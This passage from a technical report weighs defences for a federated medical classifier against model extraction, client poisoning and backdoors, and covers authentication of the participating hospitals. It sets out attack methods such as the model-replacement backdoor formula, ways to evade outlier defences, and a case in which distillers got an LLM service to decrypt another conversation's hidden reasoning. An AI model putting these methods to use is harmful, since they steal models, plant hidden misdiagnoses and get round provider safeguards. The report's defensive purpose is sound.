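- SoftTrain-ME also uses training images. For each one it requests gradients for the wrong labels as well as the right one, to estimate how similar the labels look to the server.

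The table shows the accuracy of the best copies, in per cent, by the number of layers the server held. In the fine-tuning tests, the server's layers stayed nearly constant. Attackers who used gradients made 100,000 gradient queries, and those who used training images had 1,000 images. In the last column, ten clients trained the model from scratch, and an attacker with training images had 5,000.

| Attack | What it uses | Fine-tuning, 2 layers | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | Fine-tuning, 8 layers | From scratch, 5 layers |
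|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | Noise and gradients | 91.6 | 83.5 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| GAN-ME | Noise and gradients | 91.9 | 84.9 | 18.8 | 40.0 |
| GM-ME | Similar photographs and gradients | 92.0 | 80.3 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Train-ME | Training images | 92.1 | 90.8 | 70.3 | 89.9 |
| SoftTrain-ME | Training images and gradients | 92.0 | 90.5 | 71.3 | 87.0 |
| No attack, whole network trained alone | Training images | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 72.6 |

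For fine-tuning with five layers on the server, an attacker could therefore get above 90% with 1,000 training images, or about 85% with none. When the clients trained the model from scratch, the server's layers kept changing, so gradients the attacker had collected earlier no longer matched the final model. The best copy made without data then reached only 40%. The paper's text gives about 86% for this case, but its results table lists that figure for two server-side layers, not five.

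Train-ME is the most worrying attack for an operator because it sends no queries. With 1,000 images, a network trained alone reached 49.6%, while one that started from the federation's front layers reached 90.8%. No query limit could have prevented this, since the attacker used nothing from the server except the layers that every client receives. The attack took about five minutes on one graphics card when Li and colleagues timed it with eight layers on the server.

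Keeping more layers on the server makes the model harder to copy. With eight, the same attack reached 70.3%. But moving layers to the server also exposes the clients' images more. Even going from four server-side layers to five roughly halved the error in a curious server's reconstructions of them.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence that penalises large weights in the front layers during training. This pushes many weights towards zero, which makes the front layers less useful to the attacker. With five layers on the server, a weak penalty lowered the target's accuracy from 91.7% to 90.4% and the copy's from 90.2% to 87.5%. The strongest penalty lowered the target's accuracy to 85.0% and the copy's to 76.5%. In both cases, honest users lost about half as much accuracy as the attacker, which is a poor trade-off for a medical classifier.

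The attacks worked less well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, Train-ME with five server-side layers fell more than 20 percentage points short of the target. On ImageNet, the copy was about 10 points worse even when the server held only two layers. Scans of 224 by 224 pixels may be closer in difficulty to ImageNet than to CIFAR-10, although a classifier with ten diagnoses has far fewer labels than ImageNet.

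An imperfect copy can still be dangerous. Li and colleagues used copies made with 1,000 training images to prepare altered images meant to receive a particular wrong label. All of these images fooled the original model when the server held five layers, and 34% did when it held eight.

Defences for this setting are at an early stage. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes privacy-preserving protocols for federated learning as an active area of research and calls for secure aggregation, among other measures. But secure aggregation does not change what the operator sends back to a dishonest hospital.

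### Turning query counts into days

Li and colleagues justify blocking predictions by showing that, without the block, an existing data-free attack copied the five server-side layers with high accuracy using 2 million queries. Under the running example's limits, one hospital would need 1,000 days to send that many queries, and 20 colluding hospitals would need 50 days.

| Target | Queries | One account | One hospital | 20 hospitals |
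|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 30 features | 31 | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Small network with 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 28 days | 6 days | Same day |
| Face classifier with 412,160 parameters | 41,216 | 103 days | 21 days | Just over a day |
| Five layers of VGG-11, without data | 2,000,000 | 5,000 days | 1,000 days | 50 days |

The last row is not a safe limit. The attacker in that test had no images and had to invent all of its inputs, while a hospital has thousands of real scans with diagnoses and could need fewer queries. A different target could take more queries, because the attacker in the test already had six of the 11 layers and the photographs were tiny.

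A hospital also collects the model's answers through routine use. If it uses its full allowance and saves the results, after 100 days it has 200,000 scans labeled with the model's probabilities, as many images as the whole federation used for training. Nothing in the operator's records would look unusual, because every query was about a patient. The hospital could decide years later to train a copy from the saved results.

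If the federation uses split learning, a client can also use the gradients it receives during training to try to copy the model. A hospital with 10,000 images receives a gradient for each image in each pass through its data, so ten passes yield 100,000 gradients, the same number as in the tests by Li and colleagues. The limit on predictions does not cover these gradients. However, the attacks require the client to send noise or wrong labels, which lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points when the clients trained it from scratch.

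A hospital that kept an old version of the weights needs even fewer answers to copy the model. Frequently replacing the model makes old answers somewhat out of date, but a new version usually gives the same diagnosis as the previous one for most scans.

The operator can estimate the real number for its own model by having an independent tester try to copy it. The tester gets one hospital's labeled scans and trains a series of surrogates, the first with no API answers and the others with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. A useful score is the share of the federation's advantage that each surrogate captures:

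$$\frac{\text{surrogate's accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the hospital's own model}}{\text{target's accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the hospital's own model}}.$$

If the hospital's own model is right on 80% of scans, the federation's on 90% and the surrogate on 87%, the surrogate has captured 70% of the federation's advantage. By this measure, Train-ME captured about 89% in the from-scratch tests with five server-side layers and 31% with eight.

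The tester should use scans from all 20 hospitals, since a surrogate may do well on its own hospital's patients but badly on others. The tester should also report how often the surrogate agrees with the target. With 2,000 test scans, an agreement of 95% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. If the score is already high with 1,000 answers, no practical query limit will prevent copying, and the operator has to rely on other measures such as a contract.

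### Evidence from commercial APIs

Companies that sell access to language models have dealt with extraction on a much larger scale. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovers a commercial model's last layer, which turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments. Because there are far more scores than internal numbers, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer's size and, up to a change of coordinates, its exact weights. The researchers recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. The hospitals' classifier is safe from this attack because its last layer turns perhaps 2,048 internal numbers into scores for only 10 labels.

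Most commercial extraction is imitation, which the companies call distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Resellers ran many of the accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Replacing the model did not end the copying, because MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release.

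In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The largest figure from it, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), is more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Anthropic also linked Z.ai to 3.4 million exchanges made over 17 days through 273 accounts.

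Some of the methods in that account resemble what a hospital could do with routine queries. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and kept them for training, so the traffic consisted of real users' questions. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, without having to query Claude itself. A hospital could likewise sell its saved scans and the model's answers to a company that has never had an API account.

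OpenAI described a smaller case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The attackers wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests for this reasoning from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July.

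These campaigns differed greatly in how much they asked of each account.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Account given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all exchanges | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 that day | The Straits Times |
| Z.ai, 17 days | Over 3.4 million | 273 | About 730 a day | unwire.hk |
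| Moonshot, customers' questions over ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day | unwire.hk |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 a day | The Tribune |

A limit of 400 queries a day would have forced Alibaba and Z.ai to open about twice as many accounts, but it would not have affected the last two campaigns. The hospital federation is better protected because strangers can't open accounts. The request counts also don't apply to a classifier, since one exchange with a language model can contain pages of text, while the classifier returns ten numbers.

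These accounts also do not show how much the copying helped. They count requests, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI gave no success rate, and that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

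*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected the charges as groundless. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The evidence that large-scale copying takes place is strong, since several companies describe the same methods, but it is much less certain that copying accounts for most of the copiers' progress.

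### Hiding the most informative answers

A language model's hidden reasoning, like the gradients in split learning, tells a copier more than the final answer does. Providers normally encrypt this reasoning and give the encrypted block to the customer, who returns it with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. According to Tom's Hardware, the attackers copied such a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the block's contents. The service decrypted the block for them, so they didn't have to break the encryption. Independent researchers had found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by passing a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company.

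A federation could make the same mistake if, for example, its operator gave hospitals encrypted features so that they could repeat a query without resending the image. The service should accept those features only from the account and session that received them, and no permitted request should return their contents.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported progress against these attacks in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But the attacks have continued, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

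OpenAI also tested how much seeing a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained two versions of the same student model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the version with the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when both could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse with less. Hiding the most informative answers therefore slows copying in some conditions, but the ordinary answers are already good training material.

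### Tracing a copy with a watermark

A watermark is an unusual behaviour deliberately added to a model so that its owner can recognise it later. For example, the operator might train the classifier to give arbitrary labels to 100 strange images that no doctor would send. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match about 10 of the 100 by chance, and would have less than a one in ten million chance of matching 30 or more. If a suspicious model matches 80, it almost certainly derives from the operator's model.

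Watermarks work best when the thief has the weights. A federation that releases its finished model could watermark each hospital's copy with different marked images, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the hospital it came from. Further training can weaken the marks, and two hospitals that compare their copies may be able to find and weaken them. The operator should also publish a hash of the marked images and their labels before releasing the model, so that nobody can accuse the operator of choosing them afterwards.

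A hospital that copies the model by training a surrogate on the API's answers about ordinary scans never sends the odd images, so the surrogate may not learn the operator's labels for them. DAWN, a method from 2019, puts the watermark into the answers instead. The API gives each client wrong labels for under 0.5% of its queries and keeps a list of them. A surrogate trained on those answers tends to repeat the mistakes.

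At a rate of 0.5%, each hospital would get up to ten wrong diagnoses a day, which rules the method out. NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A medical operator can't do that either, because a mistaken suspicion would harm patients. The operator could slightly change the probabilities without changing the diagnosis, but a surrogate is less likely to learn such a faint mark, and rounding may remove it.

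Without altering any answers, the operator can also look for shared mistakes. If a suspicious model makes the same unusual errors as the federation's classifier on scans it has never seen, it may be a copy. This is weaker evidence than a watermark because every model misclassifies some of the same scans, so the operator would have to show that models the hospitals trained independently make those errors much less often.

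All these methods require access to the suspected copy. The operator can test a copy that a hospital sells or offers as a service, but will probably never find out about one that the hospital uses only on its own patients.

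## Checking what poisoning a client can still do

A model API stops hospitals from downloading the model, but they still have to send something for it to learn from. A dishonest hospital can corrupt its training examples (data poisoning) or corrupt the update it sends, whatever its data look like (model poisoning). It may want to make the model worse, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the answer only for images with a feature the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker who wants healthy patients diagnosed as diseased could teach the classifier to label any scan with a certain mark in the corner as diseased. The attacker could then change a scan's result by adding the mark, without needing a surrogate model or thousands of queries.

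### Replacing the model in one round

In ordinary federated learning, one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call the method model replacement. The attacker starts from the current global model *G* and trains a version *X* that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. If it sent *X*, averaging would dilute the backdoor. So it sends

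$$\tilde L = \gamma\,(X - G) + G,$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the client's weight in the average, or 20 for one of 20 equally weighted hospitals. Late in training, the honest hospitals' changes mostly cancel out, so their models average roughly *G*. The server then computes

$$\frac{19}{20}\,G + \frac{1}{20}\big(20\,(X - G) + G\big) = X.$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in *G* and 0.53 in *X*, the attacker sends 1.10. The average of nineteen 0.50s and one 1.10 is 0.53.

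Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones or those in front of a striped wall, as birds. It had only nine training images for the striped wall. After one dishonest update, the model made the intended mistake almost every time, and its accuracy on the main task did not drop. The backdoor then faded gradually. The success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three images, so it may not hold for every car with the feature.

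Data poisoning was much weaker than model replacement. It failed to plant the backdoor in one round, and over many rounds an attacker needed 20% of the clients to do as well as model replacement did with 1%. Among 20 hospitals, an attacker would need four for data poisoning but only one for model replacement.

### Attacking a model that the client cannot see

Without *G*, the attacker can't compute $X - G$. Suppose it uses a guess, $G'$, in both places in the formula. The new global model is then

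$$X + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)(G - G').$$

With 20 hospitals, 95% of the error in the guess $G'$ ends up in the model. If $G'$ is a version the operator released a round or two ago, the error is small and the attack may well work. If $G'$ is a surrogate trained on the API's answers, the attack should fail even if the surrogate agrees with the target on every scan, because its weights can be completely different. The resulting model would differ from both *G* and *X* and would probably be broken.

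That is still a successful attack for someone who wants to do damage, and there are easier ways to do it. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, had dishonest clients send random noise instead of trained parameters, which requires no knowledge of the model. Ordinary federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients did this, which would be two hospitals out of 20.

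Hiding the model with cryptography doesn't prevent a client from poisoning it. In FuSeFL, each hospital in a pair holds one share of each parameter. If one hospital adds 100 to its share before returning it, the parameter in the pair's result rises by 100, even though the hospital knows neither the old value nor the new one.

Model replacement could even work under encryption that allows arithmetic. A client that trains the encrypted model on backdoor examples has *G* and *X* in encrypted form. In principle, it can multiply their difference by 20 without decrypting anything. The client can't test the result before sending it, but can check later through the API. Marx and colleagues note that Poseidon and Hercules, which train encrypted models, have no dedicated defence against poisoning.

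If the operator weights updates by the number of examples each client reports, a client can also gain influence by overstating how much data it has. If a hospital with 10,000 of the federation's 200,000 images claims to have 190,000, its weight rises from 5% to 50%. The operator should agree on the weights in advance, or at least cap them.

### Limiting what a client can submit

What a client can do to the model depends mostly on what the server accepts from it.

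| What the client submits | Designs | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full update to a model it can read | Parameter release; API for the finished model only | Yes, including model replacement | Yes |
| A full update to a model it cannot read | Poseidon, Hercules, FuSeFL | Yes; replacement is harder but may be possible | Yes |
| Features and labels, sometimes with an update to the front layers | Split learning | Only in the front layers, if the server averages them | Yes, including features that match no real image |
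| Predictions on shared examples | Distillation | No | Wrong predictions, with limited influence |
| Training examples | WW-FL; an enclave that trains and sends the update | No, if the protection holds | Yes, including backdoors |

An enclave moves a hospital from the top row to the bottom one because the attested program computes the update. The hospital can still choose the images and labels, but it can't multiply the result by 20. WW-FL has the same effect. Marx and colleagues explain that its protocols stop a client from giving the servers inconsistent shares, but not from changing its data before sharing it.

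Split learning is harder to judge. The server computes the gradients for its own layers, so a client can't submit those directly. But it can influence their size. If the server's first layer computes $y = Wh$ from the features *h*, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h^{\top}.$$

Features that are ten times too large make this gradient ten times larger if $\partial L/\partial y$ stays the same. The operator should therefore cap the size of the features and the number of training steps each hospital gets.

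Ordinary bad data may also do more harm here than in federated averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that simply training on backdoor examples immediately breaks systems in which the server applies each client's gradients directly to the model. Federated averaging cancels out most of the attack's effect. A split-learning server that updates its layers after every batch resembles the more vulnerable systems, but this comparison is indirect and would need to be tested.

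### Poisoning the predictions in distillation

In distillation, each prediction a client sends is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, so the client can't scale its contribution up. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients are dishonest, the server's average for an image is

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\bar Y_{\text{dishonest}}.$$

Suppose the honest hospitals give a scan a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 40% chance of being normal. One dishonest hospital out of 20 that answers "normal" with certainty changes this to 57% and 43%. It takes four such hospitals to make "normal" the more likely answer. Roux and colleagues prove a related limit on training. The error in the server's gradient is at most proportional to $\alpha$, because the distance between two lists of probabilities is bounded.

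Roux and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, nine of them dishonest. In the mildest attack, the nine agreed on a random label for each image. In a stronger one, they chose the label that the honest clients thought least likely. In a third, they chose the label least similar to the honest clients' top choice, such as "dog" for a ship. The table shows the server model's accuracy in per cent, with plain averaging and with ExpGuard, the defence that the paper proposes.

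| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, ExpGuard | CINIC-10, plain average | CINIC-10, ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | – | 80.2 | – |
| Random label | 84.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 78.8 |
| Least likely label | 73.4 | 85.4 | 54.6 | 77.4 |
| Least similar label | 68.4 | 85.5 | 45.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard gives each client an outlier score over all the shared images and reduces the client's weight round after round if the score stays high. Attackers can evade this by sending less extreme predictions. For each image, they look at the honest clients' predictions and copy the most harmful one. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy without an attack was 66.8%, a model protected by ExpGuard fell to 49.3% or 46.4%, depending on the attack. Plain averaging did slightly better against these disguised attacks.

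The attackers in these tests could see every honest client's predictions before sending their own. An operator can prevent that by keeping all predictions secret until the round closes, though a hospital could still estimate the others' predictions with its own model. The tests also gave all clients similar data, and the attacks aimed only to lower accuracy. A backdoor should be harder to plant through predictions, since the attacker can't add marks to the shared images. But the attacker can still give false labels to any that already have the feature it wants to use as a trigger.

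In these experiments, the server sent its weights to every client at the start of each round, so the attackers had white-box access. Even so, the random-label attack by nine of them lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. Nothing about the model was secret, so the protection came from restricting uploads.

### What WW-FL's poisoning tests measure

Marx and colleagues compared WW-FL with ordinary federated learning when some clients mislabel their data. They made 1%, 10% or 20% of the 1,000 simulated clients malicious. These clients kept their images but changed the labels in one of four ways:

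- Random flipping gives each image a random label.
- Targeted flipping relabels every image of one class as another class.
- Static flipping reverses the list of labels, so that with ten labels numbered from 0, label 3 becomes 6.
- Dynamic flipping trains a surrogate on all the malicious clients' data and gives each image the label that the surrogate considers least likely.

Dynamic flipping was the strongest attack. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, it caused drops in accuracy to below 30% under ordinary federated averaging. WW-FL also lost accuracy, especially when the malicious clients were concentrated in a few clusters. But whether they were concentrated or spread evenly, WW-FL was never less accurate than the ordinary system, as long as every cluster had an honest majority. Marx and colleagues conclude that WW-FL doesn't strictly need further defences against data poisoning.

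Both systems faced only data poisoning. In the ordinary system, a real attacker could have used model replacement, the attack WW-FL is best placed to prevent, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of hiding the model.

The two systems also trained differently. A WW-FL cluster pools the data of ten clients, so if two of them are malicious, about 64 images in a batch of 80 still have correct labels. In ordinary federated learning, a malicious client trains for five passes on only wrong labels before the server averages its model with the rest. WW-FL also used larger batches and a higher learning rate, and was more accurate even without an attack. Pooling could explain much or all of WW-FL's advantage.

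Hiding the model probably made little difference to the strongest attack, because at the highest poison rate the 200 malicious clients had 40,000 images between them, counting duplicates, which is plenty to train a good surrogate. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require training the same clusters on the same pooled data twice and showing the attackers the current model in only one of the runs.

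The tests say little about backdoors either. Marx and colleagues concentrated on attacks that lower overall accuracy, and a good backdoor hardly changes it.

### What robust aggregation adds

The server can combine updates with a rule that limits the effect of unusual ones, instead of taking a plain average. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on a small, clean dataset of its own.

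These rules help most against clients that can send anything, but they can make the result worse when clients can only send bad labels. Suppose four honest hospitals want to change a parameter by 0, 0, 0 and 10, because the last one treats different patients. Their average is 2.5. A fifth hospital with wrong labels sends −2. The plain average of all five is 1.6, while the trimmed mean drops −2 and 10 and gives 0, which is further from the honest average of 2.5. If the fifth hospital could send −1,000, the plain average would be −198 and the trimmed mean would still be 0.

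*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that poisoned clients follow the training procedure and falsify only labels, which limits how far their gradients can stray. Under that assumption, the plain average has a smaller worst-case error than the leading robust rules if honest clients' data differ enough. Experiments with up to 10% of clients poisoned supported this result. A plain average may therefore be the better choice for a federation that trains in attested enclaves, although the proof doesn't cover hospitals that also alter the images.

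The operator needs some protection where clients can send arbitrary updates, but attackers have found ways around the defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made backdoors easier to plant, because an attacker could submit a model close to *G* that had a good chance of being selected outright. Taking the median of each parameter lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Capping the size of updates and adding noise weakened the backdoors, but some still worked when 5% of the clients in a round were dishonest, and one hospital is 5% of this federation. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoors also made the model much less accurate.

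More recent attacks are stronger. Marx and colleagues cite PoisonedFL (2025), which broke eight leading defences without knowing honest clients' models. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which a coordinating server collects the malicious clients' updates and adjusts them to pass the defence. The attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the level of guessing, despite a defence that tracks each client's past updates. The coordinator knows which defence the operator uses. It estimates what honest updates look like from the updates its own clients compute, before it alters them. Those clients need the current global model to compute the updates, so withholding it would make this attack harder.

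Shaaban and colleagues also propose a remedy. The server predicts each client's update from its earlier ones, excludes clients whose updates don't fit the prediction, and reconstructs the model without retraining from scratch. Accuracy recovered to about 90% with at least 20 times less computation than retraining. But they designed both the attack and the defence, and the defence can't be relied on until others have tried to break it.

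Such defences also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates they have to compare. Servers that hold the updates as secret shares can compare them without reading them, but this takes more time and traffic. In WW-FL's prototype, plain averaging took almost no time, while the trimmed mean took about five and a half minutes and 1 GB of traffic, and FLTrust took nearly half an hour and 5.3 GB. Marx and colleagues reduced the traffic to about 12 MB by ranking a random sample of 100 parameters and excluding the clusters that most often had extreme values. This method took over nine minutes because the servers had to exchange more messages, and it discards four out of ten clusters.

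### Poisoning tests before launch

The operator should run the whole training process with a tester playing the dishonest hospitals, first one of the 20 and then four. The tester may submit anything the server accepts, including noise, scaled updates and false data counts where the design allows them. The tester should run each attack three times, once knowing the current weights, once knowing only the last released version, and once knowing only the API's answers. The difference in how well the attack works across these runs measures how much hiding the model protects against poisoning. If hospitals can submit only training examples, that difference may be close to zero.

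Overall accuracy is not enough to judge the results. If 1% of scans show a pacemaker and an attacker teaches the classifier to label all of them healthy, overall accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point. With 2,000 test scans and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is 1.3 points, so the damage could easily go unnoticed.

The tester should therefore plant two backdoors, one that uses an artificial mark and one that uses a natural feature such as a pacemaker. For each backdoor, the tester collects scans of diseased patients that contain the mark or feature, counts how many the model classifies as healthy, and compares this with the number for a model trained without the attack. If none of 200 such scans triggers the backdoor, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The tester should also continue honest training for another 50 rounds to see whether the backdoor fades.

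The operator should also test any robust aggregation rule without attackers. This test should check accuracy for each hospital and each diagnosis, because a children's hospital or the only centre that treats a rare disease will often look like an outlier.

These tests show how easily someone could plant a backdoor, but they can't show that the finished model has none, because the operator doesn't know which feature a real attacker would choose. With enough compute, the operator can train 20 more models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and look for scans on which one of them disagrees with the full model. A cluster of disagreements on scans that share a feature could be a backdoor from the missing hospital, or it could be a disease that the full model learned to recognise only from that hospital's data. A doctor has to look at the scans to tell which.

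## Authenticating clients and limiting what each may ask

Every limit described so far, from the 400 queries a day to the cap on a hospital's weight in the average, works only if the operator knows which hospital sent each request. This requires a procedure that starts before a hospital gets an account and continues after it leaves.

### From enrolment to revocation

The operator first enrols the hospital as an organisation by calling it on a number from a public register, confirming that the person who signed the agreement works there, and giving the hospital a permanent identifier. All of the hospital's accounts, keys and budgets will be tied to that identifier. The operator should also ask who owns the hospital, because two hospitals in the same chain may act as one party.

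The hospital then needs a key pair. It keeps the private key and gives the operator the public key. A certificate authority, which can be the operator, signs a certificate that links the public key to the hospital's name.

Whoever generates a hospital's private key could keep a copy and impersonate the hospital. In NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning, the project administrator could do this to any hospital. The administrator runs a tool that makes a password-protected "startup kit" for each participant, and NVIDIA's *Identity Security* lists the participant's private key among the kit's contents. Flower, another open-source framework, handles this better because its server needs only each client's public key, according to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*. A hospital can therefore generate its own key pair and never share the private key.

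The operator can authenticate each connection with mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the current exchange. The server checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and confirms that the right authority signed the certificate. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an old connection, because each new connection involves fresh random numbers.

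Some hospitals have a proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it. This breaks mutual TLS, because the proxy doesn't have the hospital's private key. NVIDIA tells sites to let these connections through the proxy without decrypting them. Sites that can't do so can use ordinary TLS and include separate proof of identity in every message.

The certificate identifies the hospital, but to authorise each request the operator also needs to know which account sent it and what that account may do. When a user logs in, the service issues a token, which is a short signed record of the account, its role and an expiry time. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it before running the model. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so the server should accept a token only over a connection that uses the same hospital's certificate.

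Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, but 15 minutes is still long enough for a script to use up an account's 400 queries. If the operator also limits each account to 100 queries an hour, the thief gets at most 100.

Certificates also expire, FLARE's after 360 days, and the hospital has to renew them in time. NVIDIA notes that administrators have to restart the affected FLARE processes after replacing a certificate, because a process loads its identity only when it starts. If a certificate expires on a Saturday night, the hospital may have no classifier until Monday, so renewal should be automatic and begin weeks ahead. Renewal is also a good time for the hospital to confirm which staff still need accounts.

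Finally, the operator has to be able to revoke access. A hospital that left the day after renewing a 360-day certificate could otherwise connect for almost another year. The operator adds the certificate to a list that the server checks and cancels the hospital's tokens. It also closes the hospital's open connections, because mutual TLS checks a certificate only when a connection starts. It should then try the old key to make sure the server refuses it. In Flower, a removed client can return only with a new key pair. Revocation doesn't delete answers the hospital has saved or remove its contributions from the model.

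### What each check proves

Mutual TLS proves that the client has the private key. A token proves that someone with the right credentials logged in recently, but someone else may now be using the session. Remote attestation proves which code is running, if the hardware is sound. A hospital could pass all of these checks and still label every pneumonia scan in its training data as healthy. An attacker preparing an altered image could also pass them, using the same key, token and software as a doctor reading a scan.

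Attestation is the only one of these checks that restricts how a client computes its contribution. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using attestation to detect clients that tamper with training. Its system, Sentinel, runs training outside the enclave and monitors it with a small recorder inside.

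The operator adds monitoring instructions to the training program before distributing it. During training, the recorder logs the order in which the program's steps run, *CF*, and how the program uses important variables, *CV*. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay unchanged. The weights, gradients and loss may change, but only through the proper steps, so a new set of weights has to come from the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the gradients. At the end of the round, the enclave signs a hash of the two logs, the client's update $\delta$ and a number *ch* that the server issued for that round:

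$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(CF,\, CV,\, \delta,\, ch)\big).$$

Because *ch* is new in each round, a client can't reuse an old report. The server compares the logs with what honest training would produce and discards the update if they differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 clients and two datasets of small images. Some attacks redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and others replaced the honest update with a harmful one. Backdoor attacks never succeeded against Sentinel. They succeeded 8.4% to 70.5% of the time against plain averaging, and at least 97.8% of the time against Krum, which selects a single client's update.

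On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, monitoring increased training time by 8.7% to 20%, and the server checked each report in less than 7 milliseconds. The largest reports were about 119 kB for 256 images. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 images would send 4.6 MB for each pass through its data, which is small compared with a 100 MB update.

Every attack in the tests changed something that the recorder monitors, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Zhang and colleagues claim the best results against attacks that only aimed to lower accuracy, but in one case they report, taking the median of the updates reached 68.5% and Sentinel reached 67.2%.

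Sentinel's assumptions also suit a hacked device better than a dishonest hospital. It assumes that the operator is honest, that nobody can tamper with the recorder, and that the attacker broke in through a software flaw. It doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, but a hospital physically controls its own hardware. The dataset becomes read-only before training begins, but a hospital that falsifies its labels before that point would pass every check, and the server has no correct labels to compare them with.

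Sentinel solves only part of the problem for a federation that wants to withhold its model, because clients still receive the weights and the server sees each client's update. Combining Sentinel with secure aggregation would require the enclave to mask each update before signing it. Training entirely inside an enclave restricts contributions in much the same way and also hides the weights.

### How FL-Net, FLARE and Flower control access

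*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes a new framework for medical research. FL-Net lets researchers search for suitable patients across hospitals, ask each hospital for permission and then train a model on the approved data. The team plans to use it in 10 hospitals in nine countries, but ran its tests on a single server.

| | FL-Net | NVIDIA FLARE | Flower |
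|---|---|---|---|
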